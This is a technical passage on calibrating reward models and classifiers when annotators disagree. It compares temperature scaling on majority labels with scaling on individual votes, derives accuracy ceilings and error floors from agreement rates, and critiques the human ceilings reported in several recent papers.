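All three methods improved the score against the majority vote and worsened it against a random annotator. The remaining error was concentrated in the middle cluster. If the clusters are equally large, a model that assigned probability 1 to every majority label would be 30 percentage points too confident on a third of the examples, or 10 percentage points overall. This is close to the reported error.

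Temperature scaling divides the score difference between two responses by a number T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Suppose that on pairs where annotators split 70–30, a reward model gives the response most annotators prefer a probability of 0.80, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.39. If the developer fits T to individual votes, the best value for these pairs is 1.64, which lowers the probability to 0.70. If she fits it to majority labels, that response is always labelled the winner, so the log loss falls from 0.22 at T = 1 to 0.06 at T = 0.5 and keeps falling as T approaches zero.

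In practice, the temperature T doesn't reach zero because the response the model rates higher loses the vote on some pairs, and extreme confidence on those pairs greatly increases the loss. Baan's perfect model has no such pairs, so fitting a temperature to majority labels would turn all its correct probabilities into 1. In the three-cluster example, the fitted temperature was 0.62.

Tao and colleagues prove that fitting the temperature to majority labels gives a lower value than fitting it to the annotator distribution, provided the model's probability for the majority label is already above that label's share of the votes. They also prove that the error on individual items grows with disagreement, but that proof assumes the model's confidence doesn't depend on how much annotators disagree, which shouldn't hold for a good reward model. Their measurements on photographs are more convincing.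 After ordinary temperature scaling, the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who chose its predicted label rose from about 2 points on the least disputed images to about 18 on the most disputed.

### Results with real votes

The photographs come from *CIFAR-10H*, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small images in ten classes. Tao and colleagues also used 3,113 items from ChaosNLI. They fitted each recalibration method on half the data and tested it on the other half, with two models per dataset. The table gives random-annotator ECE in per cent.

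| | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not recalibrated | 4.97 | 4.99 | 27.79 | 35.97 |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 4.29 | 4.48 | 10.55 | 11.63 |
| Temperature fitted to softened majority labels | 1.57 | 2.37 | 4.16 | 2.65 |
| Temperature fitted to one random label per item | 1.45 | 0.81 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
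| Temperature fitted to all votes | 1.51 | 0.85 | 3.22 | 3.45 |

Ordinary temperature scaling did less harm here than in the three-cluster example. It improved the random-annotator score for every model, and by more than half on ChaosNLI. The models started out so overconfident that even fitting to majority labels made their probabilities less extreme, though not by enough. For ResNet-50, the majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while the full votes gave 3.18.

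More flexible methods didn't help as long as they used majority labels. Tao and colleagues tried one that predicts a separate temperature for each item, and another, Dirichlet calibration, that can adjust each label's score using all the others. Both had higher error than ordinary temperature scaling for all four models. When Dirichlet calibration used the full votes as its target instead, its errors were between 0.72% and 3.19%. This is strong evidence that the labels were the problem, because nothing else about the method changed.

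The small differences in the ChaosNLI columns mean little. Each draw has only one label per item, which biases ECE upward, and averaging over 100 draws doesn't remove that bias. With about 1,560 test items and the ten bins that three-label confidences can reach, even a perfectly calibrated model would probably have an ECE of 2 to 3%. The methods that used individual votes may therefore be close to perfect on this measure, and we can't rank them from the table. Using the vote shares as the observed frequencies would have reduced the bias.

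### Recalibrating with one label per item

A single random label per item worked about as well as all 51 or 100, because temperature scaling fits only one number for the whole dataset. One label gives almost no information about how annotators split on that item, but the labels can be pooled across items to fit the temperature. If 1,000 pairs split 70–30 and each has one random label, about 700 labels favour the popular response, and the log loss is lowest at nearly the same temperature as with the full votes.

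Many preference datasets have one label per pair, so developers who fit a temperature to them are already using a better target than the majority vote. Collecting more labels and taking the majority would make the fit worse. Tao and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10H, where the random-annotator ECE of ordinary temperature scaling rose as more annotators contributed to each majority label. A developer who has several labels per pair should keep the individual votes or draw one at random.

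However, the annotator's label has to be drawn at random. If a dataset discards outlying judgements before release, as HelpSteer3-Preference does, the remaining labels are no longer a random sample, and a temperature fitted to them would probably be too low for the original population.

### Recalibrating with majority labels only

Some datasets publish only the majority label. For these, Tao and colleagues soften the labels before fitting the temperature. They first calculate ε, the average probability that the model does not give to the majority label. They then take a share ε away from each majority label and spread it evenly over all K labels, so the target for the majority label is

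1 − ε + ε/K

If a reward model gives the majority response an average probability of 0.80, ε is 0.20 and the targets become 0.90 for the majority response and 0.10 for the other. The fitted temperature can then no longer push every probability towards 1.

This cut the error by 47 to 77% on the two datasets with real votes, compared with ordinary temperature scaling. But the method has no information about the annotators and estimates their disagreement only from the model's predicted probabilities. If a model gives the majority label 0.99, the method would barely soften that label, however much people disagree. An inaccurate model often gives the majority label a low probability, so the method would soften the labels a lot even if every vote were unanimous.

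The amount of softening matters. With ε fixed at 0.1, the error for ResNet-50 rose to 7.44%, higher than with unsoftened majority labels. The developer can't check a guessed amount without some individual votes, and a single vote per item would make guessing unnecessary.

Tao and colleagues also report results on two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, both with synthetic annotators. For ISIC 2019, they used published agreement rates to estimate how often dermatologists confuse each pair of conditions, then drew nine labels per image from those probabilities. For any image of a melanoma, each label had a 73% chance of being "melanoma" and a 14% chance of being "mole", whether or not the image looked typical.

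These tests show that the methods can recover a disagreement rate that the researchers built in, but not how well they work when some images are much more disputed than others. The softened labels clearly failed for one ISIC 2019 model. They gave a temperature of 3.98, compared with 2.68 from the full synthetic votes, and the error fell only from 17.04% to 15.49%. None of the four datasets contains preferences between responses, so the size of the gains for reward models remains unknown.

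### Training on votes instead of verdicts

Majority labels can cause the same overconfidence during training. If a share π of annotators chose A, the average log loss over their individual votes is

−π log f − (1 − π) log(1 − f)

which is lowest at f = π. If the developer replaces the votes with the majority label A, the loss is −log f, which is lowest at f = 1. She doesn't need to calculate vote shares to avoid this, because treating each vote as a separate training example gives the same average loss.

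Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* that, for ambiguous items, the distribution of annotators' labels is itself the ground truth, so a model trained on single labels has to learn false confidence.

Rating scales raise a similar problem. Researchers who collect ratings from 1 to 5 often average them or convert them to yes or no before training. After averaging, a 1 and a 5 look the same as two 3s. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* (ICML 2026) trains models on the full distribution of ratings instead. Across several subjective tasks, these models were better calibrated, needed much less recalibration afterwards, and predicted about as well or better.

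Comparisons of this kind can mislead, because a model trained on newly collected votes may improve simply because those votes correct wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separate this effect from that of training on vote shares. They collected about six new judgements per image for handwritten digits (MNIST) and for computer-generated blends of two digits. They trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels, and on the new vote shares. Corrected labels can't explain a difference between the last two, because each image's most popular digit is the same in both.

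The *KL divergence* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' vote shares. It is the extra log loss from using the model's probabilities in place of the vote shares, and it is zero for a perfect match. The table gives the results for LeNet, the most capable of the three networks.

| Training labels | Handwritten, unanimous | Handwritten, disputed | Blended, unanimous | Blended, disputed |
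|---|---|---|---|---|
| New majority | 0.175 | 1.661 | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| New vote shares | 0.181 | 0.669 | 0.262 | 0.479 |

Training on vote shares instead of majority labels made almost no difference on images where everyone agreed, but it made a large difference where people disagreed. On disputed blended digits, the average confidence was 0.73 after training on majority labels and 0.61 after training on vote shares. The two simpler networks also improved most on disputed images.

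Some of this advantage is expected, because the models trained on vote shares were tested against vote shares too. But they were also more accurate against the majority labels, by 2.9 points on disputed handwritten digits and 4.4 points on disputed blended digits.

Pavlovic and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to language tasks or large models. People disagree about a digit because it is hard to read, not because they have different values. A reward model also has to predict from the text which pairs people will disagree about, which may be harder than noticing a smudged digit.

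*SCALE* (2026) tested how much the benefit of softening training labels depends on knowing which items are disputed. Softening the labels of pathology images more where pathologists agreed less lowered ECE on low-agreement images by 35.2% on average. Softening all labels equally lowered it by 20.8%, and softening them based on an estimate of agreement made without the actual votes lowered it by 29.2%. More than half of the gain therefore came from making the model less confident in general. Before any softening, ECE was between 0.111 and 0.310 on low-agreement images and at most 0.035 on high-agreement ones, though chance variation also inflates ECE more on disputed items.

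### When the majority is a sensible target

If annotators nearly always agree, the majority label and a random annotator's label are nearly always the same, and so are the two scores. Tao and colleagues conclude that choosing between the two targets rarely involves a real sacrifice. For developers who also need good majority-label calibration on disputed data, they suggest recalibrating to the annotators first and then applying ordinary temperature scaling. If each step fits a single temperature, the second undoes the first, because dividing by two numbers in turn is the same as dividing by their product, and the second fit would return the model to the temperature that majority labels give. It would be simpler to keep two temperatures, one for each target.

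The majority vote is the right target when the event being predicted is a majority vote. If three moderators decide by majority whether to remove a post, and 70% of all moderators would remove it, the correct forecast for removal is 0.78. The test panels must be the same size as the real ones.

A developer can calculate that 0.78 from the 70–30 split, but she can't recover the split from a forecast of a large panel's majority vote, because the forecast would be close to 1 for both 70–30 and 95–5. The calculation is valid only if 0.70 describes each pair, not if it is an average over pairs on which annotators are unanimous, some one way and some the other.

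Majority labels also suit a developer who only has to choose one response to show everybody. She needs to know which response more people prefer, and accuracy against the majority label directly measures how often a model picks that response.

Adding annotators makes the majority-label score more accurate if they disagree mainly because of independent mistakes, but less accurate if they disagree mainly because their tastes differ. The votes alone don't show which case applies, so a developer who has individual votes can report the scores against both the majority label and the individual votes, along with the number of annotators per pair.

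A developer who has only majority labels can still learn from the direction of the calibration error. Suppose annotators split 70–30 on every pair, and a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.90 but the favourite wins the majority vote on only 80% of pairs. A random annotator would agree with the model 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so the model is overconfident by 10 points against the majority and by 28 points against individual annotators. Overconfidence against the majority normally means even greater overconfidence against individual annotators. Underconfidence against the majority is ambiguous, because even a model that predicts the annotators' split exactly shows it.

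## How well can any model score when annotators disagree?

If annotators split 70–30 on a pair, even a perfect model will disagree with three annotators in ten. Disagreement therefore sets a *ceiling* on accuracy, the highest value any model could reach, and a *floor* on error or loss, the lowest value any model could reach. Without knowing these limits, a reader can't tell whether a model with 70% accuracy is weak or perfect.

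The limits depend on whose judgement the model has to predict. They are simplest when the reference is one randomly drawn annotator.

### The limits for one random annotator

Let π be the share of annotators who prefer response A. A model that picks A matches a random annotator with probability π, and a model that picks B matches with probability 1 − π. It can't do better than pick the more popular response every time, so its accuracy over many pairs is at most

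E[max(π, 1 − π)]

For the Brier score, suppose the model gives A a probability of f. Its expected score on the pair is

π(1 − f)² + (1 − π)f² = (f − π)² + π(1 − π)

The first term on the right is zero when f equals π. The second doesn't depend on the model, so the floor is the average of π(1 − π).

When f = π, the log loss equals the entropy of the split, −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π), so the lowest possible log loss is the mean entropy over all pairs. The loss is in nats if the logarithms are natural.

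| Split | Two annotators agree | Accuracy at most | Brier score at least | Log loss at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 60–40 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 70–30 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 80–20 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 90–10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 100–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

A model can reach an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, apart from chance variation, however much annotators disagree. If π is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A, a model that gives A a probability of π on every pair is perfectly calibrated to such annotators.

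All these limits assume that the model is given the two responses but not the identity of the person judging them. A personalised model can exceed these limits. For example, if 70% of annotators always prefer the shorter response and the other 30% always prefer the longer one, a model given each annotator's preference could predict every label correctly.

### What an agreement rate reveals

Many papers publish a pairwise agreement rate but not the individual votes. Two random annotators agree on a pair with probability π² + (1 − π)², which equals 1 − 2π(1 − π). If G is the average of this over all pairs, the Brier floor is exactly

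(1 − G) / 2

When annotators agree 73% of the time, an often-quoted rate, the best possible Brier score is 0.135. A model that scores 0.15 on such data is close to that limit, while one that always answers 0.50 scores 0.25.

The agreement rate doesn't determine the accuracy ceiling, but it does limit it. Let u be the majority's lead on a pair, which is 0.4 for a 70–30 split. The agreement rate on that pair is (1 + u²)/2, and the best accuracy is (1 + u)/2. Knowing G therefore fixes the average of u² at 2G − 1, but leaves some freedom in the average of u. Since u lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than its own square, so its average is at least 2G − 1. The average of u also can't exceed the square root of the average of u². Together, these two facts give

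G ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2G − 1)) / 2

With G at 0.73, the ceiling is between 0.73 and 0.84. Two imaginary datasets produce the extremes:

| | Every pair splits 84–16 | 46% of pairs unanimous, 54% split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy ceiling | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Brier floor | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Log-loss floor | 0.441 | 0.374 |

On the second dataset, a perfect model is always right about the unanimous pairs and can only guess on the rest. The two datasets also have the highest and lowest possible log-loss floors. The first allows higher accuracy but has the higher floor, because a perfect model can never be certain about any of its pairs.

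The limits for some other agreement rates are:

| Agreement rate | Accuracy ceiling | Brier floor | Log-loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.220 | 0.610–0.632 |
| 0.73 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.135 | 0.374–0.441 |
| 0.80 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.100 | 0.277–0.352 |
| 0.90 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.050 | 0.139–0.207 |

The formulas require exactly two possible labels, so they don't apply if annotators can also call a tie. They also require independent judgements. If two annotators discuss their answers first, they will agree more often than they would have independently, and every estimated limit will be too optimistic.

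An agreement rate can reveal overconfidence before anyone computes a calibration score. Suppose a reward model has a mean confidence of 0.90 on pairs where annotators agree 73% of the time. Its accuracy against a randomly chosen annotator is at most 0.84. For any choice of bins, ECE is at least the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy, so here it is at least 0.06. For a half-disputed dataset, where the ceiling is 0.73, it would be at least 0.17.

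This check can show that a model is miscalibrated, but not that it is well calibrated. On some datasets with 73% agreement, a mean confidence of 0.80 would be compatible with perfect calibration without being evidence for it. The agreement rate also has to come from the same kind of pairs as the test set. If the test set is small, chance can push the measured accuracy above the ceiling and the measured ECE below 0.06.

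### Beating an annotator without passing the ceiling

The inequality shows that the agreement rate, G, is the lowest value the ceiling can take. Researchers often mistake it for the ceiling itself because they assume a model can't agree with people more than they agree with each other.

A human annotator is an imperfect predictor of other annotators. When every pair splits 84–16, an annotator picks the less popular response on 16% of pairs, and the next annotator disagrees with her on most of those. The two agree 73% of the time. A model that always picks the popular response agrees with the next annotator 84% of the time, which is 11 points higher and the highest rate any model can reach.

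In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found in simulations that a model could beat the agreement rate, and that this was easier when annotators were noisy and applied different standards. This fits the formula, because the agreement rate falls faster than the accuracy ceiling as near-unanimous pairs become disputed. Moving every pair from 100–0 to 90–10 lowers the agreement rate by 18 points and the accuracy ceiling by 10.

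Papers still use the rate at which annotators agree with each other as the standard for LLM judges. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six people, working in three pairs, check whether 90 model responses broke particular rules. Its judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, so the paper describes the judge as about as consistent with people as people are with each other. That is fair, but it doesn't mean the judge has little room to improve. The limits apply to any labels with two options, and an agreement rate of 88.9% puts the ceiling between 89% and 94%, which is 2 to 7 points above the judge's score. With only 90 human comparisons, the 88.9% could easily be five points off.

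If the target is an unobserved correct label for each pair, annotator disagreement doesn't limit a model's true accuracy, because the model could be right about every pair even if people aren't. Mistakes in the test labels would still limit its measured accuracy.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that accuracy against combined human labels can be a lower bound on accuracy against the correct label. The bound can't hold if the model shares the annotators' biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

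### Why small panels make the ceiling too high

A developer who has several votes per pair might estimate the accuracy ceiling by averaging the share of votes on the majority side. With small panels, this average is too high because she uses the same votes to identify the more popular response and to measure its share, so any lead that arises by chance counts toward the estimate.

The effect is easiest to see when annotators guess at random. The true ceiling is then 0.50. But five votes can't split evenly. They split 3–2 with probability 20/32, 4–1 with probability 10/32 and 5–0 with probability 2/32, so the average majority share is

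0.625 × 0.6 + 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.0625 × 1 = 0.69

The next table gives the expected majority share for panels of different sizes.

| True split | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 9 annotators | 15 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 70–30 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 90–10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The bias is largest on the most disputed pairs and almost disappears on clear ones. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce it. A million evenly split pairs with five votes each would still give an estimated ceiling of 0.69.

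The pairwise agreement rate compares one annotator with another without first choosing a winner, so two votes per pair are enough for an unbiased estimate. The estimate of the Brier floor is unbiased for the same reason.

### The ceiling of 0.741 in TASTE

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected preferences from professional designers. Two groups of five compared images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, which gave 4,320 pairs with five votes each. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%.

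The paper's "leave-one-out" ceiling of 0.741 is the average share of votes that went to the majority choice. The paper describes it as the accuracy of a single designer against the majority of the other four, but the formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it counts the tested designer's own vote as part of the majority she is trying to predict.

A real leave-one-out test removes an annotator's vote before comparing it with the majority of the other four. A tie among those four counts as half right.

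| Split | Share of pairs | The paper's formula | Leaving the tested vote out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| **Average** | | 0.741 | 0.602 |

The difference comes entirely from the 3–2 pairs. If a designer is one of the three, the other four are tied, and if she is one of the two, the others oppose her 3–1. Designers who guessed at random would score 0.50 on this test, as they should, but the paper's formula would give them 0.69.

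Zhu and colleagues compare the majority share with what random raters would produce, but their summary table lists the chance value as 0.625, which is the probability of a 3–2 split, not the average majority share. The observed 0.741 is therefore 0.054 above chance, not 0.116. Their significance tests use the full distribution of splits, so this error doesn't affect the finding that the designers agreed more than chance would predict.

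A small network trained on the dataset matched the panel's majority on 61.1% of pairs, which the paper places 13 points below a single designer. But if the five designers are like random draws from a larger population, the vote splits imply that a sixth designer would match the panel's majority on only 61 to 62% of pairs. By this corrected figure, the network is about as good as a new designer. The nine ready-made models in the study scored between 49.9% and 54.3%, which is clearly worse.

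A perfect model could score higher than a new designer. Two designers agree at a rate of 0.576, so the ceiling against one random designer is at most 0.695. The majority of five is easier to predict than one designer, and the observed splits are compatible with a ceiling between 0.70 and 0.81 against that majority. The 0.741 figure is in this range, so it may be roughly right as a limit for a perfect model, though it greatly overstates what one designer would score.

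The paper's other ceiling, 0.767, assumes that a perfect model would be right on every 5–0 and 4–1 pair and could only guess on the 3–2 pairs. But on a pair that the population splits 70–30, a 3–2 vote favours the more popular response 70% of the time, so an ideal model would do better than guessing. It would also sometimes be wrong on 4–1 pairs, when most of the annotators happened to prefer the less popular response. The paper's warning that any accuracy above 0.78 suggests leaked test data is therefore a little too strict.

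### A human ceiling for synthetic speech

Choosing which pairs to include can raise a ceiling further. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic quality scores predict which of two synthetic speech clips people prefer. One of their six datasets, TTS-HP, compares four commercial systems, with 15 votes on each of about 2,700 pairs. They report a human ceiling of 0.764 for it. The best single predictor reached 0.528, barely above chance.

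The 0.764 is the share of listeners who sided with the majority, measured only on pairs with a "clear majority", a term the paper doesn't define. If 15 people voted at random and a researcher kept only the pairs with at least 11 votes on one side, the average majority share on those pairs would be 0.76, so the ceiling could arise without any real agreement.

Asonitis and colleagues also ran a much better test, splitting each pair's 15 listeners into two random halves and checking whether the halves had the same majority. The halves agreed on 53% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On an older dataset called BVCC, where many clips have audible defects, they agreed 81% of the time.

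The 53% half-panel agreement implies a far lower accuracy ceiling than 0.764. If every TTS-HP pair had the same split, that split would be about 56–44, and any other mix of splits with the same agreement would lower the ceiling. No predictor could match a random listener on much more than 56% of pairs, or the majority of all 15 listeners on more than about 67%. These are upper limits, so the best predictor may be much closer to the true ceiling than the paper's comparison suggests. The poor scores on this dataset show that listeners hardly agree about these clips, and are weak evidence about the predictors themselves. Asonitis and colleagues partly make this point when they attribute the collapse to near-chance agreement among listeners.

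On BVCC, a predictor called SCOREQ scored 0.909, above the human ceiling of 0.887, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers scored SCOREQ against the listeners' average ratings, while the ceiling records how often one listener sided with the majority. An average is easier to predict than one listener's judgment, so 0.887 was not a limit on SCOREQ's score, and exceeding it isn't a superhuman result.

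Ceilings for different measures can't be compared either. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, report a ceiling of 0.737 for a model that predicts how safe streets look to people. The number is similar to the others, but it is a limit on correlation rather than accuracy.

### Estimating the Bayes error

The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. For preference pairs labeled by a random annotator, it is 1 minus the accuracy ceiling, or E[min(π, 1 − π)]. Researchers usually estimated it by training classifiers or comparing the distributions of the two classes, which is difficult when the inputs are as complex as text.

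In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) showed that an analyst can use *soft labels*, the probability of each label for each item, to estimate the lowest error rate any model could achieve. She averages the smaller probability from each item. If splits on three pairs are 90–10, 70–30 and 60–40, the estimate is (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40)/3 = 0.27. The method requires neither a model nor the text of the responses. With exact probabilities for 1,000 pairs, the estimate would be within about 2 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time.

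Exact probabilities are rarely available, and using vote shares from a few annotators reintroduces the small-panel bias. Ishida and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows from another source which label is more probable for each item. For preferences, the analyst would count how often annotators voted against the response that most people favour. On a pair that splits 70–30, a single vote has a 30% chance of going against the favourite, so one vote per pair would be enough for an unbiased estimate.

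The true favourite is usually unknown, but an analyst can pick a likely favourite using some annotators' votes and check how often the other annotators chose it. The pick will sometimes be wrong, so this estimate of the ceiling is too low on average. The raw majority share is too high on average. With enough pairs, the true ceiling should lie between the two estimates, which are 0.60 and 0.74 for TASTE.

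Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that vote shares never overestimate the Bayes error on average, and that the size of the bias depends on how disputed the items are. With m votes per item, the bias on one item is at most

π(1 − π) / (|2π − 1| × m)

For five votes, this limit is 0.02 on a pair with a 90–10 split and 0.50 on a pair with a 55–45 split. Near an even split, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes.

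The result is reassuring for easy tasks. For the CIFAR-10H photographs, sorted into two classes with about 50 labels per photograph, the new bound limits the bias to 0.003, where the earlier bound allowed 0.557. But that calculation relies on a good classifier erring on only 0.05% of the photographs. Disputed preferences are nearly the opposite case, because even a good model would err on many pairs, and each pair has only three to five votes.

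The votes must come from the same process as the test labels. The people who assigned the original labels probably saw the photographs at full size, while the annotators who supplied the 50 votes saw small, blurry versions and disagreed more. The Bayes error estimated from their votes was higher than one model's actual test error, which would be impossible if both sets of labels had come from the same process. A ceiling estimated from crowdworkers' votes could mislead in the same way if experts labelled the test set.

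Ushio and colleagues show that calibration alone doesn't make a model's probabilities a reliable substitute for annotators' votes, though using them would be cheaper. If annotators split 90–10 on every pair, favouring A on half of the pairs and B on the other half, a model that always gives 0.50 is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities imply a Bayes error of 0.50 instead of the true 0.10. They prove that one recalibration method, *isotonic calibration*, gives the correct Bayes error with enough data if the original probabilities put the items in the correct order. It fits a curve that never falls as the model's probability rises, and it needs only one human label per item. The ordering condition is hard to meet for preferences, because the model would already have to rank all pairs correctly by the share of people who prefer A.

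### How far the estimate can move

The choice of estimator can determine whether a model appears to have reached its ceiling. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows this on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. The paper groups the labels into seven categories and examines a classifier that disagreed with a random annotator 38.8% of the time.

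Estimating the error floor directly from vote shares gave 0.258, so the classifier seemed to have plenty of room to improve. A Bayesian method called NSB, which corrects for small samples by averaging over many possible label distributions, gave 0.391, slightly above the classifier's actual error. A third estimate, made from vote shares after an attempt to remove careless labels, gave 0.197.

Inoshita used different annotators to estimate the error floor, meaning the error no model could avoid, and to test the classifier. The floor's estimated share of the classifier's error then ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A share above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that the floor estimate is too high, not as evidence of a superhuman classifier.

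He also ran simulations in which he knew the true floor, 0.261. The table gives the average error of three estimators.

| Estimator | 3 labels per item | 5 labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | −0.072 | −0.044 |
| Mixture model | +0.001 | +0.003 |
| NSB | +0.064 | +0.040 |

The mixture model learns from the whole dataset how votes typically split, then uses that pattern to adjust the vote shares on each item. It did best, but the simulated data came from the same family of distributions it assumes, so it would probably do worse on real data. The true value lay between the vote-share and NSB estimates in all 100 simulated datasets.

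Inoshita's most cautious conclusion is that at least 33% of the classifier's error is unavoidable. This figure uses the floor with careless labels removed, which suits a test set labelled only by careful annotators but is too low for the actual test. If a random annotator is sometimes careless, no model can predict her careless votes, so the error they cause is also unavoidable. The 33% is therefore a safe minimum, but the unavoidable share on the actual test labels is probably higher.

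The same kind of adjustment works on preference votes. For TASTE, a symmetric beta distribution of π across pairs reproduces the shares of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes to within half a percentage point. The resulting accuracy ceiling is about 0.66 against a random designer and 0.76 against the majority of five. Other distributions could fit five votes per pair just as well and would give ceilings of 0.63 to 0.69 against a random designer.

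## Does a low calibration error show that a model knows which comparisons are disputed?

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model can distinguish disputed comparisons from agreed ones. For example, 90% of annotators might prefer response A on each of 500 pairs, and annotators might split evenly on each of another 500. If one random annotator labels each pair, A wins about 700 times out of 1,000. Apart from chance variation, a model that gives A a probability of 0.70 on every pair then has an ECE of zero, and so does a model that gives 0.90 on the agreed pairs and 0.50 on the disputed ones.

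Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models either, since each matches a random annotator 70% of the time. But only the second model would help a developer find disputed pairs, whether to collect extra votes on them or to leave them out of a benchmark. The Brier score does distinguish the models, at 0.21 for the constant model and 0.17 for the second, which is the lowest achievable score on these pairs.

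### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score differs because it also rewards a model for giving different probabilities to pairs with different win rates. Let n_k be the number of pairs to which a model gives the probability f_k, ȳ_k the share of those that A wins, and ȳ the share A wins overall. Then

Brier score = Σ_k (n_k/n)(f_k − ȳ_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/n)(ȳ_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term, *reliability*, is the squared version of calibration error, so lower is better. The second, *resolution*, measures how much the win rates in the model's groups differ from the overall rate. The third, *uncertainty*, is the score of a model that always predicts the overall rate.

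| Model gives | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every pair | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 or 0.50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

ECE covers only the first column, and the other two depend on how the developer codes the pairs. If she enters each pair in both orders, uncertainty rises to 0.25 and the resolutions to 0.04 and 0.08, while the Brier scores stay the same. The constant model now has some resolution because it identifies the popular response on the agreed pairs, although it still doesn't distinguish those pairs from the disputed ones.

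Lane points out that the decomposition is less useful for continuous scores. If every pair has a different predicted probability, each group contains a single label, resolution equals uncertainty, and the whole Brier score counts as reliability. Developers can bin the predictions, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because predictions within a bin differ.

### The loss from grouping unlike pairs

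Another decomposition compares the model with the annotator distribution on each pair. Write c for the share A wins among all pairs with the same prediction f. The expected Brier score is

E[(f − c)²] + E[(c − π)²] + E[π(1 − π)]

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls the middle term the *grouping loss*. It is the variance of π among pairs that the model gives the same probability. For the constant model it is 0.2² = 0.04, since π is always 0.2 away from 0.70. The last term is the Brier floor.

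The Brier score alone doesn't reveal the grouping loss. As Perez-Lebel and colleagues note, a score of 0.15 could come from an ideal model on a hard task or a poor model on an easy one. They also construct a classifier that is calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet gives the wrong probability for every item. This can happen whenever its errors never move a prediction to the other side of 0.5.

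For datasets with one label per item, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They put items with similar predictions in a bin, split each bin into groups by the items' features, and compare the groups' average labels. For example, a bin might contain equal numbers of coding and creative-writing pairs, all with a prediction of 0.70. If A wins 80% of the coding pairs and 60% of the creative-writing pairs, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. It could be higher, because π may also vary among the coding pairs. Wide bins exaggerate the loss by combining pairs that the model gave different predictions, so their method subtracts an estimate of this effect.

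Image and language networks have both shown grouping loss, notably when the test data differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis of grouping loss to language models' confidence in their own answers.

Preference datasets with two votes per pair allow a more direct estimate of the grouping loss. If every pair with a prediction of 0.70 split 70–30, two annotators would agree on 58% of them. In the example they agree on 66%, because they agree on 82% of the 90–10 pairs and half of the evenly split ones. The grouping loss is half the difference between the two rates, or 0.04. This calculation requires independent votes and enough pairs with nearly the same prediction.

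### When the groups are people

The same averaging can hide differences between annotators. Suppose half of the annotators prefer response A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 is calibrated for the annotators as a whole, but its prediction is 30 points too low for the first half and 30 points too high for the second. A developer who shows everyone response A would satisfy most of the first group but disappoint 70% of the second.

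A closer reading of the responses can't fix this, because the missing information is who is judging. *Calibration within groups* requires

E[Y | f, g] = f

for every group g. In words, among all judgements by members of one group with the same prediction, A must win at the predicted rate. The model in the example could meet this condition by taking the group as an input and giving 0.90 or 0.30. Its best possible Brier score would fall from 0.24 to 0.15.

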